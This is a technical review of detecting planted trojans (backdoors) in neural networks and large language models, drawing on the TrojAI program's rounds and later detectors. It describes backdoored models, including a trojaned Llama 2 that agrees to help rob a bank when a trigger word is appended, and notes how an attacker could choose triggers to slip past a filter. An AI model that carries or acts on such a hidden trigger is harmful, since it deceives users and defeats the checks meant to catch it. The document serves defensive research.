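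The need for labeled models showed most clearly in the January 2022 text round. Its 210 public models covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each detector, and many of the detectors were poor. After NIST released the hidden models, Huster and colleagues added the test set to their training data, roughly quadrupling the number of examples, and evaluated the detectors on the holdout set. Every detector then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. The team concluded that the method generally needs about 50 labeled models.

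The fewer models a team has, the harder it is to tell a real trace of a trojan from a coincidence. As a rough calculation, suppose a team has 40 labeled models, half of them trojaned, and picks the 1,000 weights that best separate the two groups from ten million weights that contain no information about trojans. By chance alone, those 1,000 weights would have AUCs of about 0.85 or higher, or about 0.15 or lower. With 400 models, the cutoffs would be only about 0.61 and 0.39.

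A shortage of models does not explain the result in round 13, though, because the question-answering round had just as few per architecture and the linear method scored 0.97 there. Huster and colleagues attribute the result to differences in distribution and triggers between the public and hidden models. The networks detected invented traffic signs on street scenes, according to NIST's *object-detection-feb2023*. In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) told participants that these networks also had more spare capacity than the object detectors in the earlier round. The extra capacity could have made the trojans harder to detect from the weights. Purdue's trigger inversion still detected them with an AUC of 0.93.

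Changing only the trigger doesn't necessarily defeat the method. In the clothing experiment, Huster and colleagues trained their detector on networks with one kind of trigger and tested it on networks with the other. With sorting, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. The detector had evidently learned more than the traces of one trigger, but all the networks came from the same team, data set and training procedure.

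Subtracting a known parent's weights raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in the first object detection round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in question answering. These gains understate the parent's value, because even without the subtraction, the networks descended from the same parent and so had their neurons in the same order. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning from a single source made detection "significantly easier", and that the program trained networks from scratch whenever it could to make the problem harder and more realistic. It could not do so for object detectors or large language models.

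Outside the test, too, the parent model may be available. When an attacker fine-tunes a trojan into a public model and republishes it, the buyer can often download the original. A checksum would show only that the two models differ, which is also true of an honest fine-tuned model and its parent, so the buyer has to work out whether the changes are malicious. A large set of labeled trojaned models made in the same way is much harder to obtain.

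### Few reference models, or none

As the program's training sets shrank, some rounds came with only one clean and one trojaned model. According to Reese and colleagues, one of the most successful methods for such cases used distillation, in which a new "student" network is trained to reproduce the outputs of the network under inspection. The detector trains several students and compares their L1 norms, the sums of the absolute values of their weights, with that of the original. When the original has a trojan, the norms differ in a way that a statistical test can detect. A plausible reason is that the students are trained on ordinary inputs, which never activate the trojan, so they don't learn to copy it.

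Distillation replaces the collection of labeled models with copies that the buyer can make. It requires some inputs and extra training, so it loses much of the speed of weight analysis. Because Reese and colleagues give no scores for the method, it can't be compared with the linear one. They say that most teams adapted their detectors to work with fewer trojaned examples, or none.

Several newer methods from outside the program rely on the parent model instead of trojaned examples. *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuned language models, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and uses them to flag suspicious prompts. It reports perfect detection on five trojaned models when it subtracts the parent's weights. Without the subtraction, the method caught every triggered prompt for two of the models but only 6% to 41% for the other three, with a false-alarm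 rate of about 10%. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) judge a new model update by comparing it with earlier, benign ones.

A few clean fine-tuned models can also set the threshold for an alarm. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) uses the highest score among held-out clean models. Its detector flagged every trojaned model but also two of six clean ones, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the changes in each model to a typical size removed both false alarms, but for one family of models the threshold depended on a single clean example. TrojAI's test teams found that their program's detectors were also sensitive to training settings such as learning rate.

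*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested more clean models. The trojan made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address. A script compared each fine-tuned model with its trusted parent and a few dozen clean versions, then listed the words that the changes affected most. A large language model read this one-page list and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models and 7 of 320 clean ones. A simple set of rules applied to the same list did nearly as well, so the list probably accounts for most of the performance.

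The method found none of 48 trojaned LoRA adapters. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it adds small matrices to a model instead of changing all its weights. Bulut then ran the parent and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks that did not contain the trigger, and gave the language model a list of the differences in their output. With that list, the language model found 41 of the 48. Even a brief test of a model's behavior can therefore reveal a trojan that this kind of weight analysis misses.

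A buyer with neither a parent model nor any reference models can still look for one class that stands out, as the Q test does. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) presents a method that feeds random numbers into the network's final layers and checks whether one class scores highest unusually often. The method detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. At those rates, if only 2% of the models a buyer checks have trojans, about half of the flagged models would be clean.

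## Natural trojans, overfitting and what the detectors had learned

A good score in a TrojAI round could mean that a detector recognized trojans, or only something about how the test team had made that round's models. The test teams could check which was true because the submitted containers still ran after the rounds closed. Reese and colleagues report what happened when they ran old detectors on other models, changed the detectors' settings and combined several teams' answers. The test teams also examined clean models that many detectors flagged. Some of these false alarms may point to real weaknesses in the models, which makes it less clear what a trojan detector should look for.

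### Old detectors on other models

The test team ran the detectors from the three image rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three. The results showed a lot of specialization, even though every network did the same task, classifying invented traffic signs on street scenes. UC San Diego's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models and poorly on the others. SRI's detectors for February 2021 did well only on their own round. The Purdue and Rutgers team improved over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August models and passably on the December ones.

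Reese and colleagues count this improvement as a success for the program, but it was limited to later detectors working on earlier models. By February 2021 the team had seen the public models from both earlier rounds, so its later detectors were handling several familiar kinds of model at once. A buyer is more likely to have a kind of model that the detector's developers never saw. The December detectors faced that situation with the February models, and none of them did well.

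The test team also compared each February 2021 submission's scores on the public, test and holdout models. Purdue's second, third and fourth submissions clearly overfitted, doing very well on the public models and poorly on the hidden ones. The fifth did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than those on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

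That finding doesn't apply to every round. In the September 2021 question-answering round, Purdue's leading detector passed on the test set with a cross-entropy of 0.307 but failed on the holdout set with 0.436. In that round and those of August 2020 and January 2022, at least one detector passed on the test set, but no detector with a holdout score passed on the holdout set. Some decline is normal when a team picks the best of many attempts, and the holdout models may have been harder by chance. In the March 2021 text round, the leading detectors did slightly better on the holdout set.

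Some of the leaderboard progress was only better calibration. In the September 2022 image round, one team cut its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 this way, while its AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

### The effect of training settings

To find out which models the detectors got wrong, NIST trained a decision tree for each detector. The tree used a model's settings to predict whether the detector would classify that model correctly. It made this prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the model's learning rate was above a certain value. NIST then calculated how much each setting contributed to the prediction.

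The learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the training data all significantly affected detection across the rounds. Which well-known architecture a network used often made little difference, but the detectors did poorly on newer architectures. Networks with few classes tended to be harder to judge.

Individual results need careful interpretation because the models cover few of the possible settings. The February 2021 image round allowed about 900 million combinations, but NIST could analyze only around 300 models. In a reinforcement learning round in September 2024, one trigger pattern seemed to cut the detectors' accuracy from 88% to 29%. The analysis covered 17 detectors and the lower figure comes from 17 judgments, so the whole drop comes from a single model that most of the detectors got wrong.

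A buyer who retrains a detector for a new kind of model has to choose the detector's settings. NIST tested the effect of these settings on a detector from the International Computer Science Institute that had an AUC of 0.99 in the August 2022 object detection round. NIST varied six settings one at a time, retrained the detector with 128 values of each, and ran every version on 119 models, which produced 15,232 predictions per setting.

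When NIST varied the minimum number of examples in each branch's end point, about 1% of the detector's judgments were wrong. The error rate was 10% when NIST varied the learning rate and 21% when it varied the number of features each tree could consider. In the last case, the detector flagged clean models 27% of the time. The 0.99 therefore depends on well-chosen settings, and someone with no labeled models of the new kind would have no good way to choose them.

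A Purdue detector was less sensitive to some of its settings, though still sensitive to its learning rate. For two settings, NIST counted exactly 1,024 wrong answers, or 8 × 128, so the detector apparently misjudged the same eight models whatever the setting's value.

### Combining several teams' detectors

If two detectors make different mistakes, combining their outputs can correct some of them. To try this on the first nine rounds, the test team took every submission with a test score below 0.44 (lower is better) and trained two second-stage models to combine their probabilities into one. The first, LASSO, is a weighted sum that drops detectors that add little. The second, a support vector machine, can fit more complicated combinations. The team trained both on the test models, so only the holdout scores below are a fair comparison.

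| Round | Detectors combined | Best single detector | LASSO | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, June 2020 | 5 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| Images, August 2020 | 12 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| Images, December 2020 | 17 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| Images, February 2021 | 10 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| Review sentiment, March 2021 | 20 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| Review sentiment, April 2021 | 7 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
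| Names in text, May 2021 | 14 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 7 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| Mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 13 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

Both combinations clearly beat the best single detector in four rounds, and both lost in another four. (The report's discussion says they won in both sentiment rounds, but its figures for April 2021 show otherwise.) One problem was that many of the "detectors" were near-copies, since each team submitted several versions of the same software. In every round, at least two detectors gave almost perfectly correlated answers. A near-copy adds little information but gives the second stage another number to overfit.

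Random forests, in which each tree is trained on a different sample of the data, worked better. A simple tree for the December 2020 round first splits on the output of one team's detector, which was always either 0.1 or 0.9. If that output is 0.1 and a second team's detector outputs at most 0.67, the tree classifies the model as clean.

For December 2020, a forest using all 17 detectors scored 0.148 on the holdout set. A forest using five of them, from three teams, scored 0.149, while the best forest limited to one team's detectors scored 0.233. For April 2021, the corresponding scores were 0.203 with all seven detectors, 0.218 with four of them and 0.280 with the best single team's detectors.

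Adding another team's detector helped much more than it would have if every detector had picked up the same signal, so the detectors had evidently learned partly different things about the same models. That is encouraging, though the test team tried forests on only two rounds. A buyer would also need several hundred labeled models of the right kind to train the forest, and enough computing time to run all the detectors.

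### How a clean model comes to have a trigger

A natural trojan is a weakness that a clean model learns by itself and that behaves like a planted trigger. According to *Training with More Confidence* (2022), it can arise when ordinary training data contain a strong pattern that goes with one label.

Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Its training labels are all correct, but most of the schools have a soccer field nearby and the military bases generally do not. Because a soccer field helps predict the label, the network learns to treat it as a sign of a school. Tests on ordinary photographs seldom expose the mistake, since few bases have soccer fields. Somebody who discovers it could build a soccer field on a base, and the network might then label the base a school. The field works much like the yellow square on a stop sign,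 except that nobody put it into the training data for that purpose.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that these vulnerabilities are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted backdoors. An attacker who finds one doesn't need to tamper with the model, and defenses designed for planted backdoors are then largely ineffective.

To look for natural trojans in TrojAI's own models, Johns Hopkins APL took each team's best detector and picked the clean models that at least half of these detectors misjudged. Over the first 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, met this criterion. The share was 14% in the first image round and in the March 2021 text round, but only 1% in the September 2022 image round. These models were only candidates, since a detector can be wrong about a clean model for other reasons.

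The laboratory then checked whether the candidates had anything in common. For each training setting, it compared them with 10,000 random groups of the same size. In the March 2021 round, which used 11 data sets, half of the 36 candidates had been trained on just one, a collection of Amazon grocery reviews. The reviews may contain a pattern that works as a trigger, or the detectors may have handled that data badly.

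In the February 2021 image round, the candidates had usually undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models, even though TrojAI had introduced adversarial training partly to make natural weaknesses rarer. But many models with equally strong adversarial training raised no such alarms, so the training can't be the whole explanation.

### Searching for natural triggers with patches

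False alarms are indirect evidence, so the test team also tried to build working triggers for clean models. It used the September 2022 image round, whose networks classify traffic signs, and proceeded as follows:

1. It rebuilt the software that made the training images so that a program could calculate how each pixel of a patch affects the network's answer.
2. It placed a patch either on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture, in one of three sizes. The smallest patches on signs covered 5% to 15% of the sign, like the program's own polygon triggers.
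3. It adjusted the patch's pixels until the network misclassified as many pictures as possible in a consistent way.
4. It repeated this five times per network from different random starting points, for clean and trojaned networks alike, and measured the attack success rate.

Large patches nearly always worked, unsurprisingly, since a large enough picture in the corner can act as the main sign. Small patches in the corner typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. Small patches on the sign did better, and a few on trojaned networks succeeded more than 80% of the time.

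Many of those successful patches turned out to be the planted trigger. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time against a class with a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. After the test team removed the patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned networks had similar success rates. No remaining small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Black squares, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs worked less well than the optimized patches, so covering part of the sign did not alone explain the results.

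The test team concluded that natural weaknesses exist but are weaker than planted triggers, and that they did not appear to distort the program's scores. The first conclusion is well supported for these networks. The second is hard to extend to other rounds, because this round had only one candidate among 108 clean models and was one of the least likely to contain natural trojans that cause false alarms. The networks had also been trained against adversarial examples, which may partly explain why the patches did less damage than *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* would suggest.

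The soccer field is a different kind of weakness, since it involves an object with a meaning and no search for pixels. To measure such cases, the test team trained a network on a collection of over a million satellite images and checked whether its error rate on each type of building depended on something irrelevant, such as cloud cover. The measure is

z = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′) )

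where p and p′ are the error rates in two groups of images, n and n′ are the sizes of the groups, and p\* is the error rate of both groups together. Suppose the network misclassifies 60 of 200 cloudy pictures of hospitals and 200 of 1,000 clear ones. The error rates are 30% and 20%, and z is about 3.1, which would rarely happen by chance.

For military facilities, z was −14.3 for pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 and −15.5 for pictures from a band of five map zones between 30° and 60° east. The test team tried many time windows and zones and kept the most extreme result, but that alone would hardly produce values so far from zero. The two results may largely reflect the same pictures, because satellites tend to photograph a region at about the same local time each day. The test team postponed checking whether networks with high scores on this measure also set off more false alarms, which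 would matter most for TrojAI.

### What the test teams found in language models

The work on language models includes little on natural trojans. The test team found very few earlier studies of them and instead examined models with planted triggers to see how a trojan changes a model's internal calculations. The team measured attention, the weight a language model gives to each earlier word when it produces the next one.

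A trojaned version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, refused to help rob a bank when asked normally but agreed when the request ended with a nonsense trigger word. The model attended heavily to the trigger while generating its response. Two trojaned versions of Google's Gemma 2 also attended more to their trigger words than a clean version did. This comparison used only five prompts for each trigger, and the test team already knew the triggers.

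The Software Engineering Institute searched for a trojan without relying on attention. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal values into thousands of simpler features, on two question-answering models. One was clean, and the other had a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". If the trojan had a feature of its own, "playfully" should have changed which features were active in the trojaned model more than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but so did "talkative", an ordinary word that the researchers had included as a control, so they could not conclude that they had found the trojan.

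### Telling natural and planted triggers apart

The Purdue group's *EX-RAY* (2021) filters out false alarms from trigger inversion by checking the candidate triggers that a scanner such as ABS finds. It relies on the idea that an attacker's trigger usually has nothing to do with the classes it affects, while a natural trigger tends to include features that distinguish those classes.

Suppose the scanner finds a small patch that makes the network classify one kind of sign as another. Ex-Ray identifies the features the network uses to distinguish the two signs and compares them with the features the patch adds. If the signs differ mainly in border color and the patch adds that color, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as natural and discards it. If the patch is a yellow square unrelated to either sign, Ex-Ray keeps it and the detector reports a trojan.

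*EX-RAY* describes a false positive and a false negative. In one clean network, two signs looked so alike that a small, arbitrary change could turn one into the other. The change did not resemble any real difference between the signs, so the filter classified it as a planted trigger. In a trojaned network, the two signs had red and white borders, and the planted trigger happened to be a red polygon. Ex-Ray classified the trigger as a natural feature and the network as clean. An attacker who knows about the filter could choose such a trigger on purpose, but would have fewer triggers to choose from.

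### Whether "trojan" names a history or a property

Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when it receives a specific trigger. Only the word "backdoor" in this definition implies an attacker, and the network with the soccer field arguably meets the rest. Elsewhere they describe trojans as deliberate, and the test team labeled each model according to how the team had made it. The researchers who ran the patch experiments preferred "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because they thought "trojan" implies intent.

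In the sense that TrojAI scored, whether a model has a trojan depends on how the model was made, and a detector that examines only the finished model can only estimate this from properties that usually go with that history. Suppose a careless worker labels some pictures of stop signs that have yellow stickers on them as speed-limit signs, and an attacker deliberately does the same to the same pictures. If everything else about the training is identical, the two networks have exactly the same weights. The detector has to treat them alike, even though only one contains a deliberately planted trojan.

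The reliability of planted triggers is one such property. In the patch experiments, planted triggers worked almost every time, unlike natural ones. But the test team had discarded trojans that worked poorly, so the program's selection created part of this gap. The test teams studied less reliable trojans separately.

In 2019, the Army Research Office hoped that trojans and natural errors would differ in the shape of the boundary a network draws between classes. *Training with More Confidence* offers some support for this. It argues that a trojaned network assigns a whole hyperplane to the attacker's label, which rarely happens in benign models because their boundaries are so irregular. But the paper also treats natural trojans as a form of the same problem and proposes one training method against both. The boundary's shape may therefore separate strong triggers from ordinary errors without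 showing whether anyone planted the triggers.

The shape also depends on how the attacker trains the network. Johns Hopkins APL found signs that adversarial training influenced how well the best detectors recognized trojaned models in two rounds. It cited WaNet, an earlier attack that slightly warps the whole picture, as a possible explanation. When WaNet's makers added training pictures with random warping and correct labels, the triggers that *Neural Cleanse* reconstructed were larger and stood out less from those of other classes.

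The detectors had learned more than the quirks of TrojAI's production process. The best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In the July 2023 round, agents moved through a small world with lava in it. SRI's detector measures how slightly changing each part of an agent's observation affects its choice of action and its estimate of future reward. For example, if raising one input by 0.1 lowers the score for "move forward" by 0.5, the sensitivity is −5.

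In SRI's example, a clean agent shows strong negative sensitivities that keep it away from the lava, and a trojaned agent in the same position does not. SRI trained a small neural network on labeled agents to recognize this difference. The network reached an AUC of 0.99 in the July round and, without retuning, 0.98 in the August 2023 round, which had randomized environments.

The new environments were similar to the old ones, and the same test teams had made the agents, so this result doesn't prove that the detector would work on an unrelated task. But the signal is plausibly connected to what the trojan does, and it didn't depend on the details of one environment. A clean agent that had never learned to avoid lava might well look trojaned to this detector, but anyone about to use that agent would want to know about the flaw.

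Whether such an alarm is a mistake depends on whether the buyer wants to know if the model is safe to use or if a supplier sabotaged it. The training records would be better evidence of sabotage than the weights.

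## The language model rounds of 2024

TrojAI's first image round provided 1,000 public networks for training detectors. Its first large language model round, in April 2024, provided 12 public models and kept another 12 hidden for testing. Several detectors ranked the hidden models perfectly. In the second language model round, in October, detectors did about as well as guessing.

### Fewer models and far more possible triggers

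Large language models take a lot of computing power to train and a lot of space to store. The 24 models of the April round take up 305 GB, or almost 13 GB each, compared with about 0.1 GB for a network in the first image round. As with object detectors, the test team fine-tuned public models instead of training models from scratch. Reese and colleagues explain that the team could begin this work only after Meta released its first Llama models in February 2023. NIST describes the April models as versions of Llama 2 that predict the next piece of text, refined by fine-tuning and LoRA.

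Selection also kept the sets small. The test team trained 209 models with different settings, but the round contained only 24. A trojaned model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 0.25, and each of its triggers had to work more than 95% of the time. Twelve public models were far too few for detectors that learn from labeled examples. The linear weight method, for instance, generally needed about 50.

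Trigger inversion became harder too. A network that recognizes five road signs can give only four wrong answers for any picture, but a language model can produce any text, so the misbehavior a detector must look for is unknown. Trying every trigger is also impractical. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than a thousand years.

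A trigger can also be a topic. Reese and colleagues describe separate research in which the trigger was a topic such as computer science, so any of countless sentences could activate the trojan, and a detector would have no single phrase to recover. The program's own rounds were easier in this respect, because all their text triggers were fixed words or phrases. No round had a text trigger that changed a whole passage, the way a photo filter changes a whole image.

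### Phrases the model had memorized

In the April round, each trigger made the model produce a fixed response. Fine-tuning had repeated the triggers so often that the models learned to complete them. If the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", a trojaned model given only "mercury" would always continue with "laboratory thermometer". A detector could therefore find a trigger by looking for text that the model had memorized unusually well.

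SRI International turned this into a memorization score. It measures how strongly the beginning of a text, x, predicts its continuation, y:

MS(x, y) = P(x, y) · log [ P(x, y) / ( P(x) · P(y) ) ]

P(x, y) is the probability that the model produces x and y together, and P(x) and P(y) are their separate probabilities. If the beginning does not affect the continuation, the fraction is 1 and the score is 0.

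Suppose "mercury" has a probability of one in 10,000. In a clean model, "laboratory thermometer" follows it once in 10,000 times and has an overall probability of one in a million. With natural logarithms, the score is

10⁻⁸ × ln( 10⁻⁸ / 10⁻¹⁰ ) = 4.6 × 10⁻⁸

In a trojaned model, "laboratory thermometer" follows "mercury" 90% of the time, which raises its overall probability to about one in 10,000. The score is then

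9 × 10⁻⁵ × ln( 9 × 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻⁸ ) = 8.2 × 10⁻⁴

or almost 18,000 times as high.

Calculating P(y) exactly would mean adding up the probability of the continuation after every possible beginning, so SRI estimates it from random samples. The detector generates candidate texts, splits each one where the score is highest, and flags the model if a score is suspiciously high. On the April models, its ranking was perfect, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, but its probabilities were fairly cautious. Its cross-entropy was 0.28, the same as that of a detector that always gives the right answer a probability of 76%.

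The method assumes that the trigger and its response are rare sequences that the model has memorized. Clean models also memorize text, such as famous quotations and software licenses, which could cause false alarms. SRI also used the score to look for memorized training data in general, and it did slightly better than existing methods on a public benchmark for that task.

### Searching for the response

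The Purdue group's detector, BAIT, also had a perfect ROC-AUC, with a cross-entropy of 0.32. It searches for the response the attacker wants the model to give, rather than for the trigger.

One response in the Purdue group's experiments was "Michael! He is the best!" If a program makes a clean model start its answer with "Michael", the next words depend on the question. A trojaned model tends to continue with "He is the best!" whatever the question, even without the trigger, because fine-tuning has strongly linked the words of the response. The group proved, under certain assumptions, that the average probability of each further word in the response stays above a lower limit.

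BAIT uses this as follows:

1. It takes a token from the vocabulary and puts it at the start of the answer to each of a set of ordinary prompts.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts and keeps the few most likely candidates.
3. It repeats this for each further token and drops sequences about which the model is too uncertain.
4. It does the same for every other starting token. If any sequence stays highly probable throughout, it flags the model.

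There are only 32,000 starting tokens to try, but trillions of possible triggers. The group tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned. The 125 models included the 12 from TrojAI and three that the group had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, without access to the weights. BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, while five older search methods the group adapted to the task averaged 0.61.

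### What a perfect score on 12 models establishes

Luck is a poor explanation for the April results. If six of the 12 hidden models had trojans, a random ranking would be perfect about 0.1% of the time, because only one of the 924 ways to choose the top six is right. Repeated submissions improve the odds, and 60 random rankings would include a perfect one about 6% of the time. But four teams had a perfect score by July 2024, and when the test team revised the round, BAIT got another perfect score on its first try, without any tuning.

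The score is much weaker evidence of how often the detectors would be wrong. Even with a threshold chosen in advance, a detector that classified all 12 models correctly could still miss up to 39% of similar trojans and wrongly flag up to 39% of similar clean models, at the 95% confidence level.

A larger set made in the same way would narrow those ranges but wouldn't show whether the detectors work on other kinds of trojan. All the April models were versions of Llama 2, and all the trojaned ones had fixed triggers, fixed responses and success rates above 95%. Because the models were so similar, the round is closer to one observation than to 12 as evidence about trojans in language models generally.

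### The October round

The test team knew that memorized phrases had made the April trojans easy to find. For its later models, it kept fixed triggers but changed what the triggers did. The team used a Llama model to write altered answers to a public collection of questions and instructions, then trained on both the normal and the altered answers. In one example, the trojaned model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product. The advertisements often fit the question, and many were not in the training examples, so the model had learned a general behavior.

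| | April 2024 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Predicts the next piece of text | Follows instructions |
| Public models | 12 | 11 |
| Hidden test models | 12 | 136 |
| Total size | 305 GB | 318 GB |
| Best detection results | ROC-AUC of 1.00 | ROC-AUC below 0.6 |

According to NIST, the October round used instruction-tuned models, which developers train to answer requests. Its test set was much larger than the April round's, but the round took up little more storage. Its models averaged 2.2 GB, so most must have been either small or stored as LoRA additions to a shared parent model.

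Reese and colleagues report ROC-AUCs below 0.6 and cross-entropies above 1.0. If half of the 136 hidden models had trojans, random guessing would produce a ROC-AUC between 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of cases, so even a score just under 0.6 would be weak evidence that a detector had learned anything. Assigning every model a 50% chance of having a trojan would give a cross-entropy of 0.693, which is better than the detectors achieved, so they were overconfident as well as inaccurate.

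The new kind of trojan probably explains much of this. A search for one fixed response will not find a trojan that makes the model write a different advertisement for each question. Time may also have mattered, since the last teams finished in December and a round on removing trojans from language models began in the same month as this one.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

The April round, like earlier ones, included only reliable trojans. But a trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries, and an attacker may have many users to try it on. Weak trojans also need fewer poisoned examples, so they may be harder to notice.

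The Software Engineering Institute tested this by running existing detectors on models that NIST had trained but left out of the official rounds. It began with the August 2023 question-answering round, whose models find the answer to a question in a passage of text. The measure of success was F1, which compares the words in the model's answer with those in the expected answer and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

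For the official round, a trojaned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on both clean questions and triggered ones, where the expected answer is the attacker's. The institute chose models that met this requirement on clean questions but not on triggered ones. Most scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6. The institute then ran every submission from the performer teams up to March 2024 on these models and the clean models from the official test set.

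The detectors did almost as well as before, with a median drop in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Detectors with high official scores did not lose noticeably more than the others. The institute concluded that the detectors had not overfitted to strong trojans in that round.

The result was different for large language models, where the four tested detectors with a perfect official score varied widely on weaker trojans, and the worst fell to roughly random guessing. For this test, the institute selected 12 models trained for the April round that still scored above 0.38 on MMLU but in which every trigger worked less than 95% of the time. It tested only each team's best submission as of July 1, 2024, because detectors for these models take a long time to run.

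This shows that a perfect official score did not guarantee much about detecting weaker trojans, but it doesn't show how weak a trojan has to be to escape detection. A trigger that works 94% of the time would have counted as weak. The small number of models also makes the scores imprecise. With 12 trojaned models and, say, six clean ones, a detector that guesses at random would score anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.79 in most tests. So the worst detector may have kept some ability to recognize weak trojans, though clearly not the near-perfect ability that its official score suggests.

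One plausible reason for the difference between the two rounds is that the best April methods looked for text that a model continues almost without fail, and such text is less likely to exist when a trojan is unreliable. Several successful question-answering detectors instead analyzed the weights, which fine-tuning changes even if the trojan works badly.

### Detecting a trojan while it is active

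The institute also examined whether a trojan can be detected inside a language model when the trigger activates it. It applied a simple tool called a linear probe to the first 40 models trained for the April round, including ones that had failed to qualify.

For each trojan, the researchers collected the model's internal values at the last token of many texts. Some of the texts ended with the trigger. The probe is the difference between two averages:

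w = h̄₁ − h̄₀

Here h̄₁ is the average for texts that contained the trigger and led to the attacker's response, and h̄₀ is the average for all other texts. To check a new text, a program multiplies each internal value by the matching entry in w and adds up the results. A high total suggests the trojan is active.

The researchers trained one probe on the model's input and one after each of its 32 layers, and used the best probe for each trojan. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935. Picking the best of 33 probes inflates these figures slightly.

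A probe could do well by recognizing only the last word of the trigger. To rule this out, the researchers inserted that word into the clean texts, so that "thermometer" alone, for example, would not indicate the trigger. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, but probes after about four layers were as accurate as before. The model evidently needs a few layers to combine the trigger's words, and the signal remains detectable in later layers.

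How the test team planted the trojan mattered more than any other setting. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's response always came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. In the first case, the probe takes its reading exactly where the model is about to start the response.

Probe accuracy was also higher for trojans with higher attack success rates when the clean texts contained the trigger's last word (a correlation of 0.82), but this mostly reflected where the response had appeared in training. The correlation was 0.48 among trojans with an immediate response and −0.20 among the others.

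These probes are useful for research but don't help a buyer directly, because training them requires the trigger, and anyone who knows the trigger can search each prompt for it. Later work suggests that probes may not need the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes with a ROC-AUC above 0.99 on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a signal. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not include the trigger.

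*LoRAScan* (2026) also checks prompts as they arrive, by looking for spikes in the internal values of a LoRA adapter. Its test used 12,475 triggered prompts and the same number of clean ones, across several attacks. The method rejected 98.49% of the triggered prompts and let through 96.59% of the clean ones, compared with 72.10% and 94.39% for an older method, ONION. Another method, ConfGuard, did well only when the trojan made the model refuse a request. Refusals use predictable phrases that a model produces with high confidence, while harmful answers and negative reviews vary more. Fixed responses were also easier to detect in TrojAI's rounds.

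If only one prompt in 10,000 contained a trigger, about 0.3% of *LoRAScan*'s rejections would be correct. That rate might be acceptable if rejection only sends a prompt to a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

### Is it a security crisis?

Reese and colleagues say that large language models "represent a security crisis". In their view, the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

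The program's results support only part of this verdict. The older search methods did work poorly in Purdue's comparison, and the newer ones also failed in the October round. But in the April round, new methods could find fixed phrases and responses in models with seven billion parameters, at least when the trojans were strong. No round tested topics or conversational context as triggers, so that part of the verdict relies on outside research. Reese and colleagues also call their work on sophisticated language model backdoors "only introductory" and list larger models, reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps.

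Work published in 2026 extended what detectors can do against trojans that produce fixed responses. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner samples text from the suspect model on the expectation that memorized poisoned training data will turn up, much as SRI's method did. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the response and does not retrain the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 trojaned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, across sizes from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In a harder test, where the trojan makes the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models.

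This is better evidence than a perfect score on 12 models, although with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The tested models are also much smaller than the ones Reese and colleagues consider the main problem, which have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. A scan of the weights also cannot find malicious instructions in an agent's external memory or in the software around the model.

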